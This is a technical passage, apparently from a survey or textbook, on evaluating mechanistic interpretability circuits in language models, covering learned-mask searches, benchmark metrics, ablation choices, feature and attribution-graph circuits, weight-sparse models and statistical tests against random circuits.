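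Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2025), in *Circuit Compositions*, used a related method called continuous sparsification to select single neurons. Each neuron i has a learned number sᵢ, and its mask is σ(βsᵢ), where σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The search minimises

L(M, C) + λ Σᵢ σ(βsᵢ)

where L is the cross-entropy between the circuit's predictions and the model's, which is lowest when they agree. The constant λ works like a price per neuron. If losing a neuron would raise L by 0.03, the neuron is worth keeping at a price of 0.01 but not at 0.05. So here the researcher sets the price and the size follows, whereas in Edge Pruning the researcher sets a target size and the price adjusts.

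The factor β grows during training and pushes each mask towards 0 or 1. Without it, masks could settle in between. Suppose a later component requires a total input of at least 1, and either of two neurons can supply it. Two masks of 0.5 would meet this requirement and incur the same size penalty as one mask of 1, but we couldn't tell from them which neuron belongs in the circuit.

Learning the masks together can remove padding that ACDC keeps. Suppose removed components add nothing to the output. In the earlier pair, which adds u and −u, removing either component alone makes the circuit less faithful, so ACDC keeps both. With masks z₁ and z₂, the pair adds (z₁ − z₂)u, which stays at 0 if both masks shrink at the same rate. The size penalty therefore shrinks both masks to 0 without changing the faithfulness term, which removes the pair from the circuit.

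This is an advantage in principle, but gradient descent doesn't guarantee the smallest circuit either. Bhaskar and colleagues found that with edge masks alone the search often got stuck with too many edges, so they added a second set of masks for whole nodes. Another learned-mask method, *IBCircuit* (2026), recovered the published indirect object circuit better than ACDC did, but it did worse than ACDC on the circuit for comparing years.

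Mondorf and colleagues' method selected exactly the right neurons in four small transformers compiled from known programs. They also tested it on a trained model with 58 million parameters that performs ten operations on strings, such as copying and reversing. The circuits it found scored between 0.90 and 0.99 for faithfulness on their own operations, where 1 is perfect. But the circuit for swapping the order of two strings also scored between 0.86 and 0.94 on the three other operations that take two strings. Faithfulness scores can't show whether the operations share most of their neurons or the penalty left in neurons that swapping doesn't need.

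### Scoring a range of sizes

In the documentation model, the divergence fell from 1.2 to 0.33 to 0 as the circuit grew from 34 edges to 258 to the full 1,377. Anyone can improve a faithfulness figure in this way, so comparing two search methods by one figure each is unfair unless their circuits are the same size. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, therefore score each method at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them. At each size they compute

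f(C) = (F(C) − F(∅)) / (F(M) − F(∅))

where F is the logit of the right answer minus the logit of the answer to the corrupted prompt, and ∅ is the model with everything ablated. So f is 0 when the circuit recovers nothing and 1 when it matches the model. They then plot f against the proportion of edges k and compute two areas.

- The circuit performance ratio, CPR = ∫ f dk, is the area under the curve. Higher is better, and it favours components that help the model give the right answer.
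- The circuit-model distance, CMD = ∫ |1 − f| dk, is the area between the curve and the line f = 1. Lower is better, and it penalises circuits that do better than the model as well as those that do worse.

For a simplified example, take four sizes and join the points with straight lines.

| Ranking of edges | f at 0% | f at 10% | f at 50% | f at 100% | CPR | CMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Important edges first | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
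| Works only as a whole | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Overshoots | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1.15 | 0.55 |

Every ranking reaches f = 1 at full size, so a researcher gains nothing by showing that the whole model works. The second row gives roughly the score of a ranking with no information about which edges matter. Mueller and colleagues ranked edges at random as a control and got CMD scores of 0.68 to 0.75.

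A form of edge attribution patching did best overall in their comparison. It uses gradients to estimate the effect of every edge at once instead of ablating each in turn. Its CMD was between 0.01 and 0.04 on the indirect object task in four models, and 0.22 on the harder of two sets of school science questions in Llama 3.1 8B. Ablating edges one at a time did slightly better on the indirect object task in GPT-2 small (0.02) but very badly in Qwen 2.5 (0.49). Mueller and colleagues suggest that they may have used too few examples, and note that the effect of removing one edge may not predict the effect of removing many together.

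Circuits made of whole nodes did worse than circuits made of edges. The benchmark counts a node as all of its outgoing edges, so including one adds a lot to the circuit's size.

A method can score well across all circuit sizes and still find poor small circuits. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compared ACDC with the same kind of attribution patching at the circuit sizes ACDC chose. In models with more than 160 million parameters, ACDC's circuits kept 79 to 99% of the model's accuracy, while those from attribution patching kept 2 to 15%.

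### Circuits that outperform the model

The last row of the example has the highest CPR even though its circuit with 10% of the edges recovers nothing. Its circuit with 50% of the edges favours the right answer twice as strongly as the model does, which raises its CPR. ACDC has a similar problem when it is set to maximise the logit difference on the indirect object task. Conmy and colleagues found that this could produce circuits scoring above 15, about four times the model's own score, so they preferred KL divergence. Such a circuit is small and performs well, but it doesn't describe what the model does.

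Overshoot has since become a practical problem for the benchmark. The leading entry described in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (2025) combined several methods and had the best scores on both CPR and CMD. *Matryoshka attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026), which trains one ranking of components on randomly chosen circuit sizes, then took first place with an average CPR of 5.6, compared with 1.95 for the runner-up. CPR is the average of f over all sizes, so a score of 5.6 means that circuits recovered on average 5.6 times the model's own preference for the right answer.

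In *Slaying the Hydra*, Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026) compared these circuits with those from their own method, JuntaLearner, on the benchmark's 12 combinations of model and task. They found that most of the lead in CPR came from overshoot. The average CMD was about 0.92 for Arora and colleagues' circuits and 0.24 for JuntaLearner's. The 0.92 is worse than the random control in the original benchmark, although that control ranked edges and Arora and colleagues' circuits consist of nodes.

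*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) criticises CMD for penalising methods that correctly identify components working against the right answer, such as the negative name movers. A method that ranks these components highly will include them in its small circuits, which lowers f and raises CMD. But a circuit made only of helpful components isn't a full account of the model either, so the better metric depends on what the explanation is for.

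Both metrics also give little weight to small circuits. Circuits with fewer than 1% of the edges account for only 1% of the range that the areas cover, although these are the circuits a person might be able to understand. Vaidyanathan and colleagues illustrate this with two rankings of components in the model Qwen3-1.7B. The first recovers the behaviour from the smallest circuits onwards, while the second recovers nothing until it includes about 1% of the components, and then overshoots. The second ranking still scores better on CPR (1.01 against 0.94) and slightly better on CMD.

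Their alternative, the circuit recognition score, caps f at 1 and spaces the sizes logarithmically, so the range from 0.1% to 1% counts as much as the range from 10% to 100%. The first ranking then scores 0.76 and the other 0.59. Arora and colleagues also recognise both flaws of CPR and propose a logarithmic measure based on how often the circuit prefers the right answer. On the benchmark's faithfulness test, their circuits recover the behaviour at smaller sizes than JuntaLearner's and so have a higher recognition score, even though JuntaLearner and the score have the same designers.

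Vaidyanathan and colleagues also measure whether a circuit is specific to its task. They ablate the circuit and subtract the average damage to other tasks from the damage to the circuit's own task, scaling damage so that ablating every candidate component counts as 1. The whole model therefore scores 1 − 1 = 0, which rules it out as an explanation without counting components. However, ablating idle components does not damage any task, so adding them to the correct circuit leaves its score unchanged.

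Across 15 combinations of model and task, JuntaLearner averaged 0.48 on this measure, and Arora and colleagues' method averaged 0.36. In at least one case, their method's circuit for one task did slightly more damage to the other tasks than to its own.

### How ablation choices change the smallest circuit

A circuit search is only as reliable as the faithfulness test it uses. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* compared seven earlier studies and found that no two used the same ablation procedure. It then varied the procedure on Wang and colleagues' indirect object circuit, which originally recovered 87% of the model's score.

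| Change to the procedure | Effect on the circuit's score |
|---|---|
| Ablate edges outside the circuit instead of nodes | Much higher |
| Resample values instead of using the mean | Lower |
| Ablate at every word position, not only those outside the circuit's claims | Lower |
| Take the percentage for each prompt before averaging | Much higher |

Wang and colleagues described their circuit as a set of edges at particular word positions, so the fairest test ablates every edge and position outside that set. Under that test, the median score was well over 100%. The paper points out that Wang and colleagues might have chosen different edges if they had seen such scores. Scores also varied widely between prompts, so the circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual sentences.

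The choice of ablation can also change which circuit is smallest, even in a fully known network. One of the paper's examples is a tiny transformer compiled from a known program, which computes, at each position, the fraction of letters so far that are x's. One edge carries only information about position, which is the same for every input. Zero ablation destroys this information, so the circuit must include the edge. Resampling replaces the value with an identical one, so the circuit can leave the edge out.

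This explains a puzzling result from Conmy and colleagues. They searched with resampling but scored the search against the circuit needed under zero ablation. ACDC scored 0.68 on this transformer, where 1 is perfect. When they searched with zero ablation, it scored 1. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* instead used the circuit needed under resampling as the correct answer, and got perfect results for all three search methods it tested.

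Mueller and colleagues responded to this problem by fixing the corrupted version of every prompt in their benchmark, so all methods face the same test. But this choice favours methods that search with the same kind of ablation. For GPT-2 small on the indirect object task, one method had a CMD of 0.03 when it took replacement values from the corrupted prompts and 0.29 when it used means. Mueller and colleagues expected such a gap because the first search resembles the test more closely. A shared standard makes scores comparable, but a component can still be unnecessary under it but necessary under another reasonable ablation. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit, instead collects several search methods so that researchers can check whether they agree.

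### What a count of edges leaves out

All these methods penalise connections or components, but not the complexity of what happens inside them. Conmy and colleagues describe ACDC as a restricted form of causal scrubbing in which a node either matters or doesn't, with no claim about what it computes.

The restatement benefits from this because, drawn as a graph, it has only two edges, one from the input to a single node for the network and one from that node to the output. The benchmark avoids rewarding it by dividing the number of edges by the number possible in the graph, which gives the restatement 100%, the same as the whole model. The benchmark also adjusts for how finely researchers divide the model. For example, a single dimension of a component's 768-dimensional output counts as 1/768 of that component's edges.

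These adjustments still don't measure complexity. In GPT-2 small, an MLP block has about 24 times as many weights as an attention head, but an edge from either counts the same. A search that keeps one MLP block and drops three heads makes the circuit smaller, although the remaining part might contain a large lookup table.

Mueller and colleagues openly include a lookup table in another part of their benchmark, which tests hypotheses about the steps a model takes. They hypothesize that the model answers a multiple-choice question by first finding the position of the right answer and then retrieving the letter at that position. Because they are interested in the second step, they represent the first as a table that lists the position for every question. In the best layer of Llama 3.1 8B, swapping the position between two easy science questions produced the predicted answer 84% of the time.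 This is evidence that the model represents the position, but the explanation doesn't describe how the model finds it, and counting the explanation's steps wouldn't reveal the omission.

Small circuits can also be hard to understand. Bhaskar and colleagues reduced CodeLlama-13B from 3.9 million edges to 1,041, but they interpreted only a small region of the result and could offer only a conjecture from it.

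## Sparse feature circuits and their error terms

A small circuit can still be hard to understand if each of its parts does several unrelated jobs, as neurons and attention heads often do. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, therefore built circuits from features. A feature is a direction in a network's activations that a trained dictionary picks out, and people can often recognise what it responds to, such as plural nouns. But no dictionary reproduces the activations exactly, so these circuits also need nodes for whatever the dictionary misses. Nobody knows how to interpret those nodes, and they can account for a large part of the computation.

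### Rewriting activations as features

The dictionary is a sparse autoencoder. It rewrites an activation vector x as

x = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + b + ε

Each vᵢ is a fixed direction, fᵢ is how strongly that feature is active, b is a constant and ε is the error. Training penalises both the error and the total activity of the features, so only a small share are active at once. Marks and colleagues worked with Pythia 70M, which has six layers. They trained a separate dictionary for each attention layer's output, each MLP block's output and the residual stream (the vectors that pass from one layer to the next). Each dictionary has 64 times as many features as x has dimensions.

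The equation always holds because ε is whatever remains after subtracting the other terms. The researchers can therefore treat every feature and error as a node in the computation graph without changing the model's output. They then search for a circuit in four steps.

1. Take two prompts that differ in one respect, such as "The teacher" and "The teachers", and a score m, such as log P("are") − log P("is").
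2. For each node, estimate the indirect effect, which is the change in m on the first prompt when the node takes its value from the second.
3. Average the effects over many pairs of prompts, and keep the nodes whose average effect, positive or negative, is larger than a threshold.
4. Estimate the effect of each edge in a similar way and apply a second threshold.

Measuring every effect directly would take a separate run of the model for each node. The fastest estimate multiplies the gradient of m at the node by the change in the node's value, and needs only two forward passes and one backward pass for all the nodes. But it assumes that m changes at a constant rate. Suppose m = max(0, a − 1) and a rises from 0 to 4. The true effect is 3, but the gradient at 0 is 0, so the estimate is 0 and the search drops the node. Marks and colleagues instead averaged the gradient at ten points between the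 two values, which gives an estimate of 3.2 in this example.

The threshold keeps idle features out of the circuit. But the search scores each node separately, which is a known problem when components cancel or duplicate each other.

### Circuits for subject-verb agreement

Marks and colleagues tested the method on four kinds of sentence in which a verb must agree with its subject. In the hardest kinds, another noun comes between the two. For example, "The athlete that the managers like" should continue with "does", not "do". They measured faithfulness with the same ratio as the benchmark in the previous section, using mean ablation, so 0 means that the circuit recovers nothing and 1 means that it matches the model. To measure completeness, they computed the same ratio for the model with the circuit removed, which should be close to 0. This measure tests necessity and is weaker than Wang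 and colleagues' completeness.

| | Circuits of features and errors | Circuits of neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Nodes needed to recover performance | Fewer than 100 for most of it | About 1,500 for half of it |
| Nodes to ablate before performance disappears | A few | Hundreds |
| Average interpretability rating, out of 100 | 62 | 30 |

Machine-learning researchers rated the features and neurons with the largest effects on one of the four tasks. They may be more generous or more skilled raters than other people.

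The gap in size depends partly on what counts as a neuron. Marks and colleagues counted single coordinates of the residual stream and attention outputs as neurons, though there is no particular reason to expect these to be meaningful. Arora, Wu and colleagues later found, in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, that circuits made of MLP neurons are as sparse as those made of dictionary features.

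The errors also matter. When Marks and colleagues removed the error nodes for the residual stream, performance fell severely, and adding more features could not fully restore it. Removing only the errors for attention and MLP outputs did less damage. When they instead left every error in place and ablated a few features, the model could no longer do the task, so the errors alone are not enough.

To get a circuit small enough to read, the researchers raised the threshold until 86 nodes remained. These nodes form a plausible algorithm in which some features detect whether the subject is singular or plural, others detect where the intervening clause begins and ends, and later ones promote the matching verb form. The circuit shares over 85% of its features with the one for sentences such as "The secretaries near the cars", which suggests that the algorithm isn't specific to one kind of sentence.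 But the 86-node circuit has a faithfulness of only 0.21, so most of the behaviour depends on nodes it leaves out.

A practical task of the kind Shlegeris recommended gives better evidence that the features are informative. Marks and colleagues trained a classifier to tell people's professions from their biographies, using data in which gender predicted profession perfectly. A person then examined the features in the classifier's circuit and ablated those that concerned gender. This raised accuracy for profession on balanced data from 61.9% to 88.5%. Retraining the final step of the classifier raised it further to 93.1%, about the same as a classifier trained on balanced data from the start. Neither a whole-model explanation nor an error node would show which features to ablate.

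### How features and errors can hide the computation

Suppose a dictionary has learned nothing, so its features are always 0. The error is then the whole activation apart from a constant, and a circuit made of all the error nodes is the whole model. Marks and colleagues test faithfulness only from the third layer onwards, because earlier components mostly handle specific words, which differ between the sentences used for the search and those used for the test. That leaves four layers with three error nodes each, or 12 per token. For a six-token sentence, the circuit would have only 72 nodes and a faithfulness of 1, although none of the features work. Marks and colleagues recognise that counting an error as one node puts neuron circuits at an unfair disadvantage, so they also report results with errors removed.

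The size of the error term is a poor guide to how much computation it carries. Marks and colleagues report that error terms account for 1 to 15% of the variance in the activations. In one MLP block, the dictionary explained 99% of the variance, but replacing the block's output with the dictionary's reconstruction raised the model's loss by 0.11. In one attention layer, the dictionary explained only 83% of the variance, yet the same replacement raised the loss by only 0.01.

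Making the dictionary larger reduces the error but creates another loophole. In the extreme case, the dictionary has one feature for every activation vector in the dataset, so the error is 0 and each sentence needs only one feature per location. This is a lookup table, but its rows are stored in the dictionary, so counting the circuit's nodes misses them. A circuit that covers many sentences would reveal the problem because each sentence needs its own features, but an explanation of a single prompt would not. A description length that includes the bits needed to specify the dictionary would also count the rows.

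Real dictionaries are far from this extreme, but larger ones are closer to it. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) wrote twelve prompts that the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature that was active on all of them. They found none, and features became less general as the dictionary grew. To deal with this, they grouped related features by hand, which makes a graph easier to read but adds a subjective step.

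A single feature can also stand for a lot of computation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) point out in *Evaluating Explanations* that counting entities treats very complex and very simple ones alike. A feature whose strength is the sum of two numbers takes a different value for each total, but it counts as one node, just like an on/off feature. If a thousand earlier features each contribute slightly to that sum, a threshold on individual effects can remove them all and keep only the sum feature. Running the circuit alone would reveal the omission, because the sum feature would stay at its average value.

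### Attribution graphs

Ameisen and colleagues mainly study attribution graphs, which explain a model's output on one prompt. They use transcoders instead of sparse autoencoders. A transcoder predicts an MLP block's output from the block's input, so its features replace the block's computation instead of describing the result. In their cross-layer version, a feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones.

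Replacing the MLP blocks of an 18-layer model with features left the most likely next token unchanged on only about half of the test prompts. The method therefore adds the reconstruction errors back for each prompt studied, and freezes the model's attention patterns and normalization at their original values. The output then matches the original model's exactly, but it would match even if the dictionary were empty, so the match is no evidence for the explanation.

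The graph's nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the errors and the possible outputs. Error nodes affect other nodes but have no inputs of their own. Since the full graph can have millions of edges, the researchers prune it.

1. Take the absolute value of each edge's weight, and scale the edges into each node so that they add up to 1. This gives a matrix A of direct influences.
2. Add up the influence along paths of every length: B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I.
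3. Rank the nodes by their influence on the output and keep the top ones, up to 80% of the total.
4. Among the remaining edges, keep those that account for 98% of the influence.

This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one edge in 500. The researchers chose the thresholds by hand to keep the graphs readable, and they acknowledge that the choice is arbitrary.

Two scores measure how much of the influence comes from errors. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) gives clear definitions of both.

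- The completeness score is the share of each node's incoming influence that comes from nodes other than errors, averaged over all nodes and weighted by their influence on the output.
- The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that runs all the way from the prompt's tokens without involving an error.

Suppose a token activates feature A, A activates B, and B determines the output, but an error supplies 20% of the input at each step. Completeness is 0.8, because each node gets 80% of its input from nodes we can interpret. Replacement is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.51, because the losses compound along the path.

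Ameisen and colleagues give scores for a representative graph, in which the 18-layer model completes "Examiner interviews are available via" with "telephone".

| Dictionary of 10 million features | Completeness | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer transcoder | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Separate transcoder for each layer | 0.78 | 0.37 |

The two dictionaries explain almost the same share of each step, so path length probably accounts for most of the difference in replacement. In another of the researchers' examples, paths averaged 2.3 steps with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with separate transcoders. Raising 0.80 to the power 2.3 gives 0.60, and raising 0.78 to the power 3.7 gives 0.40. Both results are close to the scores in the table.

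Shorter paths are easier to read, but they may leave out steps the model takes. When the model completes "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the separate transcoders show features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforcing one another through several layers. The cross-layer graph merges the repeated features and doesn't show this reinforcement. If the reinforcement also occurs in the model, the cross-layer graph is less accurate despite its higher score.

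The researchers score a pruned graph by counting every removed node as an error. They use this to measure how much is lost by pruning the graph for a prompt that the model completes with an acronym.

| Share of influence the pruning aims to keep | Nodes | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

*Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) applies a stricter rule, under which only features that belong to a group count as explained.

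### What the influence scores reward

Unlike faithfulness, these scores penalise errors even when the graph includes every node, so an empty dictionary scores poorly. But a whole-model explanation can avoid errors by using the model's own neurons as features. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) notes that full MLP blocks have a replacement score of 1.0, so it compares methods that use the same number of active units per token. With 10 to 100 active units, one family of transcoders scored higher than neurons but another didn't.

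*Cross-Layer TopK* (November 2026) illustrates the same problem on a smaller scale. Its method shares a fixed budget of active features between layers, and with 360 per token it reached a completeness of 0.902 and a replacement score of 0.617. Dividing the same budget equally between layers lowered the replacement score by about 0.04. A third method had the largest reconstruction error of the four compared but the second-highest replacement score. The paper attributes this to its 452 active features per token, which give influence more paths around the error terms. So a dictionary can score better by activating more features even if it reconstructs the activations less accurately.

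Using absolute values can also assign large shares of influence to features that have no net effect. Suppose a node receives +5 and −5 from two features and +1 from a third. The first two cancel, but together they get 10/11 of the influence, while the third, which determines the node's value, gets 1/11.

The scores also omit anything the researchers freeze, such as attention patterns. If the prompt contains "Aunt Sally" and later ends in "Aunt", Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts "Sally". The attribution graph traces this to the earlier "Sally" but doesn't explain the interesting part, which is why the model attended to that word. The explanation comes close to restating the behaviour, but the scores don't penalise it because the attention pattern is frozen. Ameisen and colleagues say such omissions make some of their graphs essentially useless.

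They therefore tested the graphs by intervening on the model. Across 20 prompts, the influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of ablating the first feature. In a broader test, they disturbed the model and its replacement in the same way. One layer later, the changes in the two were similar in direction (a cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the differences grew considerably over further layers. So the graphs are more reliable as hypotheses about single steps than as accounts of long chains.

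### Networks trained with few non-zero weights

A dictionary wouldn't be necessary if the network's own components were easy to interpret. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on Python code and forced most weights to be zero by keeping only the largest ones in each matrix after each training step. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is non-zero, so each neuron has only a few connections.

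In Gao and colleagues' circuits, each node is a single neuron or a single channel (one number that a head or block reads or writes), and each edge is one non-zero weight. This rules out two of the loopholes above, because there are no error nodes and no node is large enough to contain a lookup table or a restatement. The model does have one lookup table outside this graph, which adjusts the score of every next token according to the current one. They added it so that the sparse weights wouldn't have to store common pairs of tokens. The pruning can't remove this table, but its role is easy to state.

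They looked for circuits for 20 simple tasks, such as deciding whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they learned which nodes to keep by minimising the task loss plus a penalty on the number of nodes. They replaced each deleted node's activation with its mean over the training data, then chose the smallest number of nodes that reached a loss of 0.15, or a probability of about 86% on the right answer. Fixing the loss makes circuit sizes comparable across models.

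Circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than circuits with the same task loss in a dense model that predicts its training data equally well. The circuits are sufficient for the tasks, since they reach the target loss on their own, and necessary, since ablating them made the model perform much worse.

The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 edges. One neuron in the first MLP block detects any opening quotation mark, and another distinguishes single from double. A later attention head uses the first neuron to find the mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string, where that value determines the closing mark. By contrast, Gao and colleagues say that circuits made of dictionary features need thousands of nodes and hundreds of thousands of edges. Marks and colleagues' figure of fewer than 100 nodes covers only part of the behaviour and counts each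 error term as one node.

A second circuit determines whether the model closes one or two brackets by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text. The researchers therefore predicted that a long list would dilute the signal and make the model close too few brackets. This happened in the full sparse model and in dense models of similar ability.

The automatic search left in some nodes with negligible effects, which the researchers had to remove by hand. Interpreting each of three circuits took about a day. The researchers also acknowledge that the circuits would not fully pass causal scrubbing. Resampling the supposedly irrelevant nodes is only part of that test, but even this proved much harder to pass than mean ablation.

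The main drawback of sparse models is that they need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of the same ability, both to train and to run. Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping circuits interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, and they doubt that such models will ever match the most capable ones. They also trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with learned maps between their activations. When they changed a "quotation type" channel in the sparse model and mapped the change to the dense model, the dense model became more likely to produce the other kind of quotation mark. These results are preliminary, and an explanation obtained this way again depends on how accurate the maps are.

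### Small circuits that the model does not use

Gao and colleagues' search rewards a circuit for giving the right answer, not for agreeing with the model. *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, a 2026 post on LessWrong, shows that such a search can find a small circuit for a behaviour the model doesn't have. The author trained similar models on short stories and confirmed that sparse models usually have smaller circuits. The author then invented a task no model would have learned, which was to continue a sentence with "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. The search found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time. The real task of choosing "he" or "she" needed about 10 nodes, so the size of the circuit gives some warning, but 30 nodes is still small.

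Circuits for real tasks had similar problems. In one, an attention head that normally looks back at the name attended equally to every word. The circuit still worked because it kept only channels that were nearly inactive on other words. Some nodes also changed meaning. One was active on male names in the full model but on female names in the circuit.

The most telling test used sentences with two people, in which the right pronoun refers to the first. In the search data, the two always had different genders, so a circuit could find the right pronoun by using the first person's gender or by choosing the opposite of the second person's. Of 100 search runs, 77 reached the target loss. When both people had the same gender, the full model still gave the right pronoun an average probability of 81%, but many of the circuits gave it almost none. Those circuits were choosing the opposite of the second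 person's gender, which can't be how the model does the task, even though they were all small and passed the sufficiency test.

Normalization makes such circuits easier to find. As in the work on self-repair, it scales up whatever remains after ablation, so a few weak contributions can determine the answer. Freezing normalization at its original values made the circuits much larger, but didn't consistently make them generalize more like the model. The author also used zero ablation because it gave smaller circuits than Gao and colleagues' mean ablation, but later thought this might have made the circuits less faithful. With mean ablation, even the circuit for choosing between "he" and "she" had about 100 nodes.

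A commenter who had seen similar results with another method blamed the practice of ablating everything outside the circuit at once. With enough nodes to choose from, a search can find a set whose removal happens to push the output towards the right answer. The commenter recommended ablating random or adversarially chosen subsets of the nodes outside the circuit, so that the circuit can't depend on the absence of one particular combination. The adversary needs limits, since it could otherwise break even a faithful circuit by exploiting noise in individual inputs.

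## Statistical tests against random circuits and untrained networks

A search can find a small, accurate circuit for a behaviour the model doesn't have, so we need to compare a circuit's scores with those a worthless circuit would get. This comparison can change the conclusion, as it did when six random heads mattered more than the six Mahale had selected.

Researchers can get worthless explanations for comparison by drawing random circuits from the same model or by applying the same method to an untrained network.

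### Three tests of an ideal circuit

In a statistical test, a researcher calculates the p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if a null hypothesis is true. The researcher rejects the null hypothesis if the p-value is below a chosen level, here 0.05. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues proposed three such tests in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*. In each, the null hypothesis is that the circuit is ideal, so a circuit passes if the researcher can't reject that hypothesis.

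The equivalence test checks whether the circuit performs like the model. If it does, each should outperform the other about equally often. Let Δ be the circuit's score on a prompt minus the model's score. The null hypothesis is |P(Δ > 0) − ½| < 0.1, meaning the circuit scores higher than the model on between 40% and 60% of prompts. The test doesn't account for the size of the difference, so a circuit whose score is 10 above the model's on half the prompts and 10 below on the rest would pass, while one that is always 0.001 below would fail.

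The independence test checks whether anything relevant remains outside the circuit. The researcher ablates the circuit and records the rest of the model's score on each prompt. The null hypothesis is that these scores are statistically independent of the intact model's scores. The researcher measures the dependence between the two lists, then shuffles one list many times and counts how often the shuffled lists show more dependence than the original pair. If they rarely do, the rest of the model still has information about the task, and the circuit fails the test.

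The minimality test looks for unnecessary edges. An edge's effect, δ, is the average absolute change in the circuit's score when the researcher removes it. To decide whether an effect is large, we would like to compare it with the effects of edges that don't matter. We don't know which edges those are, so Shi and colleagues add some to the circuit.

1. Add a random path from input to output, with at least one edge that the circuit lacks.
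2. Remove one of the new edges and record the change in score.
3. Repeat this for 1,000 random edges, or 10,000 for the circuits in GPT-2 small.
4. Remove an edge from the original circuit and count how many of the recorded changes its effect exceeds.

The null hypothesis is that an edge's effect on the score, measured by removing it, exceeds the effects of more than 90% of the random edges. For example, if removing an edge changes the score by 0.02, and 400 of the 1,000 random edges have larger effects, the edge exceeds only 60% of them and counts as unnecessary. A circuit fails the test if even one of its edges is unnecessary. Testing many edges creates many chances for a false alarm, so the researchers divide the significance level by the number of edges tested.

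Comparing a circuit's edges with those on randomly added paths replaces an arbitrary threshold, such as ACDC's τ, with one that depends on the model. But the test assumes that the random paths are irrelevant. If the circuit leaves out something important, some random paths will put it back, and genuine edges will then look weak by comparison.

### Results for six circuits

Shi and colleagues tested two synthetic circuits, from transformers compiled from known programs, and four that researchers had discovered in trained models. Of those four, the indirect object circuit and the circuit for comparing years are in GPT-2 small. The induction circuit is in a two-layer model and the docstring circuit is in a four-layer model, both without MLP blocks.

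| Circuit | Prompts on which it beats the model | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both synthetic circuits | None (always tied) | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | 3% | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring | 10% | Fail | Fail | Unclear |
| Indirect object | 24% | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Comparing years | 7% | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The synthetic circuits are correct by construction, so the fact that they pass is some evidence that the tests work. Every discovered circuit does worse than its model on most prompts.

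The induction circuit may have passed the independence test partly because there was too little data. Its dataset has only 40 passages, and its measured dependence rounds to 0.001, the same as for the indirect object and docstring circuits, which failed. The paper's main text reports that the docstring circuit passed the minimality test, but an appendix reports that it failed, with fewer than half of the edges distinguishable from random ones. The main text adds that random edges had almost no effect in this model, so a circuit edge needs only a tiny effect to exceed 90% of them.

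The circuits that failed the minimality test had many unnecessary edges. When the researchers removed edges from least to most important, the circuit for comparing years was just as faithful after losing about half of its edges, and the indirect object circuit after losing about a fifth.

### Random circuits of different sizes

Because few circuits could meet these ideals, Shi and colleagues added two tests in which the null hypothesis is that the circuit is no better than random ones. A circuit passes these tests if the researcher rejects the null hypothesis. Shi and colleagues drew 100 random circuits for each comparison, building each one by adding random paths until it reached a chosen number of edges.

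In the sufficiency test, the circuit must be more faithful than 90% of the random circuits. The induction and docstring circuits beat random circuits with 30% of the model's edges, and the two circuits in GPT-2 small beat random circuits with 90% of the model's edges.

How easily a circuit beats large random circuits depends largely on how many edges the behaviour requires, because a random circuit is less likely to include all of them when there are more. If a behaviour requires 50 particular edges, a random 90% of the model's edges will include all 50 only about 0.5% of the time (0.9⁵⁰). If it requires only five, a random 90% will include them all about 59% of the time.

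To pass the partial necessity test, a circuit must do more damage when ablated than 90% of the random circuits do. All four discovered circuits passed when the random circuits came from the rest of the model, but the docstring circuit failed when random circuits of the same size came from the whole model.

Whether the test can detect padding depends on where the random circuits are drawn from. Suppose a model has 1,000 edges and a behaviour needs five of them together. We pad the five-edge circuit with idle edges until it has 500.

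- A random circuit with 500 edges includes all five about 3% of the time. The padded circuit is therefore more faithful than 97% of random circuits and passes the sufficiency test.
- Random circuits from the rest of the model contain none of the five, so ablating them does no damage. The padded circuit passes this version of the necessity test as well.
- A random circuit from the whole model contains at least one of the five about 97% of the time, and ablating that one edge is enough to end the behaviour. The padded circuit does more damage than only 3% of these random circuits, so it fails.

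### How the whole model and padded circuits fare

The table compares the whole model with this padded circuit, using random circuits of matching size.

| Test | Whole model | Padded circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | Test doesn't apply | Passes if the correct circuit does |
| Independence | Passes with zero ablation | Passes if the correct circuit does |
| Minimality | Test doesn't apply | Fails |
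| Sufficiency | Fails | Passes |
| Partial necessity, against the rest of the model | Test doesn't apply | Passes |
| Partial necessity, against the whole model | Fails | Fails |

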